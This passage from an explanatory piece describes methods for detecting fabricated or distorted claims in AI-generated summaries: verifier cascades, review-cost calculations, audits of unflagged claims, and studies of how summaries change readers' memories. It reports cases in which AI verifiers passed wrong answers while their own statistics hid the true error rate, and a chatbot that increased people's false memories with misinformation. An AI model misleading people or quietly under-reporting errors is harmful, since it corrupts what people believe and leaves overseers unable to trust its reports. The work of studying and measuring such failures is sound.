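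Tools that detect invented citations face a similar problem, since a database may lack a real paper or list it in another form. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares several rules for combining three databases. Flagging a citation when any database lacked it caught 84 percent of the invented ones but also flagged 73 percent of the real ones. Flagging only those missing from all three caught 25 percent of the invented ones and flagged 5 percent of the real ones. A tool that also checked for contradictions in the details caught 82 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent. In the Inspector Marsh example, the equivalent is to search for her name and also check who actually warned the operator.

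### A cascade with a threshold of 0.99

Zhan and colleagues used a two-stage cascade to check the claims of AI research agents. For each claim, their program retrieves five chunks of 15 sentences. If an NLI verifier finds entailment with a confidence above 0.99, the claim passes. All other claims go to an LLM judge, DeepSeek-v3.2.

They tested the cascade on samples from two sets of human-labelled claims, FEVER (checked against Wikipedia) and SciFact-Open (checked against scientific abstracts).

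| | FEVER, claims | FEVER, correct | SciFact-Open, claims | SciFact-Open, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI confidence above 0.99 | 261 | 98.5% | 111 | 90.1% |
| NLI confidence 0.95 to 0.99 | 93 | 86.0% | 42 | 71.4% |
| NLI confidence 0.90 to 0.95 | 25 | 68.0% | 13 | 84.6% |
| LLM judge alone | 659 | 93.3% | 279 | 85.9% |
| Cascade | 659 | 94.0% | 279 | 86.2% |

The NLI verifier settled about 40 percent of the claims, so only the rest went to the judge. The cascade was more accurate by about five claims in one set and one in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that the cascade saves money without a noticeable loss of accuracy, at least on short texts.

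The first row matters most for catching fabrications. The verifier was wrong about 4 of the 261 FEVER claims and 11 of the 111 scientific ones. Since this stage only clears claims, these were presumably unsupported and passed without further checks. The verifier's full name includes FEVER as one of its training sets, so the scientific results are probably a better indication of its performance on unfamiliar text. Those results also show that a confidence of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99 percent chance of being right.

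Two other settings would need to change for a book. Zhan and colleagues tell their judge to assume support when the evidence is ambiguous, which keeps their estimates of hallucination conservative but would let more fabrications through. Five chunks of 15 sentences also cover only 1.6 percent of the inquiry report. Scanning all 320 chunks would find more evidence but raise the risk of false support.

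As a precaution, the judge can read the passage that the verifier found before the program clears the claim. For 20 claims, this adds only about 7,500 tokens, compared with 2.4 million for reading the whole source once per claim. A fabrication then passes only if both models misread the same passage. That can still happen. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a later audit found that two verifiers had both wrongly rejected 113 statements.

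As with claim extraction, later stages can't catch a fabrication that an earlier stage has wrongly accepted. The judge may also do worse than its usual test results suggest, because the earlier stage has already removed the easy claims, so it is better to test the judge on the claims that reach it.

The table shows what should happen to the five claims about the ferry.

| Claim | How the cascade should handle it | What could go wrong |
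| --- | --- | --- |
| A (fabricated person) | The name search finds no Helen Marsh, and a person confirms it | Another Helen or Marsh in the source counts as a match |
| B (fabricated event) | The judge finds no refusal, and a person confirms it | A model accepts a passage in which Osei hesitates |
| C (distortion) | The judge quotes the manager's order, and a person confirms it | The entailment model accepts the order and ignores who gave it |
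| D (true but unsupported) | The judge finds Bergen but not its rank, and a person decides | The judge relies on its own knowledge |
| E (faithful) | The judge finds both passages and clears it | The judge misses Lindqvist's job title and flags it |

The entailment model settles none of these five. It is useful for simpler claims that one sentence in the source can confirm, such as the ferry's departure time.

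### When errors are rare

The table shows how much a person would have to read if 50 of 1,000 claims from summaries of many documents were unfaithful. It uses the rates that Metropolitansky and Larson measured for VeriTrail on books. A search ends after *q* negative verdicts in a row.

| | *q* = 3 | *q* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged | 70 | 207 |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 35 | 43 |
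| False alarms | 34 | 163 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 15 | 7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 21% |

These are rounded averages. The false alarms at *q* = 1 waste time and may also lead reviewers to stop reading carefully, because they keep finding nothing wrong.

The real numbers could be quite different. The confidence interval for VeriTrail's recall at *q* = 3 allows for 10 to 20 missed errors. Error rates can also change with the material. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tests detectors of flaws in software automation files. One detector wrongly flagged 9.5 percent of sound cases in the main test but 14.9 percent in a test on older files, so its precision was 72 percent instead of the expected 78 percent.

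A better summariser may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested verifiers on maths problems. GPT-4o mini, acting as the verifier, accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 percent of those from a model with 14 billion. If the same holds for summaries, recall measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors will be higher than recall on a current model's errors.

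### The cost of a miss and the cost of a check

Let *K* be the cost of having a person check one claim and *M* the cost of missing one unfaithful claim. Leaving out the cost of running the detector, and assuming that the person always reaches the right verdict, the total is

cost = *K* × claims checked + *M* × unfaithful claims missed.

Lowering *q* from 3 to 1 adds 137 checks and catches about 8 more errors, or one for every 17 extra checks. This is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing 17 more checks. The same calculation shows when it is better to check nothing or everything.

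| Cost of a miss | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 2 checks | No checking |
| 2 to 17 checks | *q* = 3 |
| 17 to 118 checks | *q* = 1 |
| More than 118 checks | A person checks every claim |

If a check takes five minutes, *q* = 3 means about 6 hours of reading, *q* = 1 about 17 hours, and checking everything about 83 hours. The more sensitive setting is then worth using if avoiding a miss justifies more than an hour and a half of work. It almost certainly does for a summary that blames someone for a fatal accident, but it may not for a summary that helps an editor decide whether to keep reading a novel.

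The break-even point depends heavily on how common errors are. With *d* for the increase in recall on unfaithful claims, *f* for the increase in the share of faithful claims flagged, and *π* for the share of claims that are unfaithful, the more sensitive setting pays when

*M*/*K* > 1 + *f*(1 − *π*) / (*dπ*).

Here *f* is 0.136 and *d* is 0.157. If 14 percent of claims are unfaithful, as in the VeriTrail book data, checking is worthwhile when a miss is at least about 6 times as bad as having to do one check. If 1 percent are, a miss has to be 87 times as bad. Each remaining error therefore takes more checks to find when the summariser is more accurate.

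When a detector scores each claim, a similar rule applies to each one. If a claim has probability *p* of being unfaithful, the expected loss is *pM* if nobody checks it and *K* if someone does, so a person should read it when *p* > *K*/*M*. If a miss is as bad as 20 checks, a person should read every claim with more than a 5 percent chance of being unfaithful. But the score has to be a real probability, and *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* warns against assuming that it is. The remedy is to group labelled claims by score and count the errors in each group, as Zhan and colleagues did. The labelled claims should come from the same kind of summary, because *p* also depends on how common errors are.

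The harm from a missed error also varies within a summary. Claim C is an accusation that Lindqvist gave an order that led to an accident, while a wrong departure port would probably harm nobody. A sensible policy would send every claim about blame, injury or death to a person, whatever the detector's verdict. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* lists harm and reversibility among the reasons for choosing an action, but keeps them separate from the verdict on the evidence, so claim D may be harmless enough to leave in the summary and still be unfaithful.

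Recall alone can make a cascade look better than it is, because a system that sends nearly everything to a person will catch nearly everything. Rajput and colleagues tested a stronger verifier on harder maths problems, and it missed only about 5 percent of the wrong answers. But it rejected 46 percent of all answers when 39 percent were wrong, so about a fifth of its rejections were mistakes. A fair comparison of two cascades therefore needs the number of claims each one sends to a person as well as its recall.

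### Auditing the claims that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged claims shows how many false alarms there are but not how many errors the detector missed. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the claims it passed.

If a share *r* of the unflagged claims is unfaithful, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate *r* among unflagged claims is 1 percent, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9 percent chance of containing no errors. So if such a sample contains none, the error rate among all unflagged claims is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the sample contains one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

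With *q* = 3 in the example above, 15 of the 930 unflagged claims are unfaithful, or 1.6 percent. A sample of 300 unflagged claims would contain about five unfaithful ones on average, and the chance that it would contain none is 0.3 percent. With *q* = 1, 7 of the 793 unflagged claims are unfaithful, and the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none is about 4 percent. An audit of this size would therefore very probably find missed errors at either setting.

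The limit assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. An auditor who overlooks a third of them can only conclude that the rate is below 1.5 percent. The sampled claims should also come from many documents, because errors in one summary often have the same cause. A single summary with 20 claims is too small for this kind of sampling, so if the summary matters, a person should check all 20.

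Auditing an unflagged claim usually takes less time than checking a flagged one. The detector passed the claim because it found support, so it can show the auditor the passage. The auditor needs to search further only if that passage doesn't support every part of the claim.

The audit can fail if the detector, or a similar model, does it, as an experiment by Rajput and colleagues shows. They had one model solve school maths problems and a second model accept or reject each answer, then repeatedly retrained the first on corrected versions of its rejected answers. Throughout the retraining, about 3 percent of the answers sent to users were wrong according to the second model, but 14 to 32 percent were wrong according to the answer key. The exact figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large and was not visible in the system's own statistics.

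Flags need auditing too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, fewer than half of the statements that the verifier rejected were real hallucinations. In the same study, automatic correction introduced a third of the errors that remained at the end, so a corrected sentence should go through the whole cascade again. Mixing flagged and unflagged claims in the auditor's list, without labels, keeps the detector's verdict from influencing the result.

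Finally, an auditor who sees only extracted claims can't tell what the extractor missed. Including some whole sentences from the summaries in the audit solves this, because the auditor can check whether the extractor took the right claims from each one.

### What to show the reviewer

For a distortion such as C, the reviewer needs only the claim and the line where the manager gives the order. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that selected sentences take much less effort to review than full passages. Each sentence should link to its page in case the reviewer needs to find out who "he" is.

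A claim that something is absent from the source requires more evidence, because the reviewer has to judge the search as well as its result. For Inspector Marsh, the program should show every match for "Helen", "Marsh" and any alias, even if the matches refer only to a ticket clerk and a salt marsh. It should also show the most closely related passages, here those about other inspectors and about who warned the operator. If the source is a scanned document, the program should also search for likely misspellings, because a scanning error can hide a real name.

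Osei's refusal takes longer to check because he appears so often. In the earlier example, his name is in 180 of the report's 469 chunks. Reading those 180 would take well over two hours. A list with one line of about 20 words per chunk would take about 15 minutes to read, and the reviewer could open any line that looked relevant. It should also include passages that refer to him without naming him. The passages closest in meaning to a refusal should come first, followed by everything about him on the night of the accident.

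The screen should also show how much of the source the program searched. The reviewer needs a "can't tell" option so that an unclear case doesn't become an approval.

### When the summary changes the reviewer's memory

Reviewers who already know the source, such as a lawyer who worked on the inquiry, can check claims quickly, but reading the summary may change what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or a misleading AI-generated summary. Those who read the misleading summary remembered the event less accurately.

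*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among participants, 83.6 percent of those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference.

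Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent, so people who read the misleading summary did no better than chance on that detail. The summary may have done less damage than the 39-point gap suggests, because an accurate summary could have reminded people of the right sign. They remembered other things well. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 96.6 percent knew whether the scene took place during the day or at night.

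The experiment differs from document review. People saw a 25-second video once and couldn't go back to it. The researchers also deliberately swapped the signs in the summaries, so the error is a distortion like C. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would come to remember an invented inspector.

The result applies most directly to reviewers who work from memory. The readers who labelled *FABLES* knew their books and seldom needed to reread them, so a plausible error in a summary could have changed what they remembered of a scene. Timing may make this worse, because a reviewer typically reads the summary just before judging it. SmarterArticles describes an older experiment with 1,242 people, in which misleading information did more harm when it came just before a memory test than when it came right after the event. Someone who has never read the inquiry report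 has no memory of it to distort, and someone with the right page open can correct a false memory at once.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, though the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Reviewers should probably check a doubtful claim against the source before asking a chatbot about it.

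Warning reviewers to be sceptical may not be enough. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews. The participants trusted the reviews more, but the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they realised.

It is safer for reviewers to consult the source before they see the claim. For B, the screen could first show the question "What did Osei say about sailing?" with the relevant passages. The reviewer would write a short answer and only then see the claim that Osei refused to sail.
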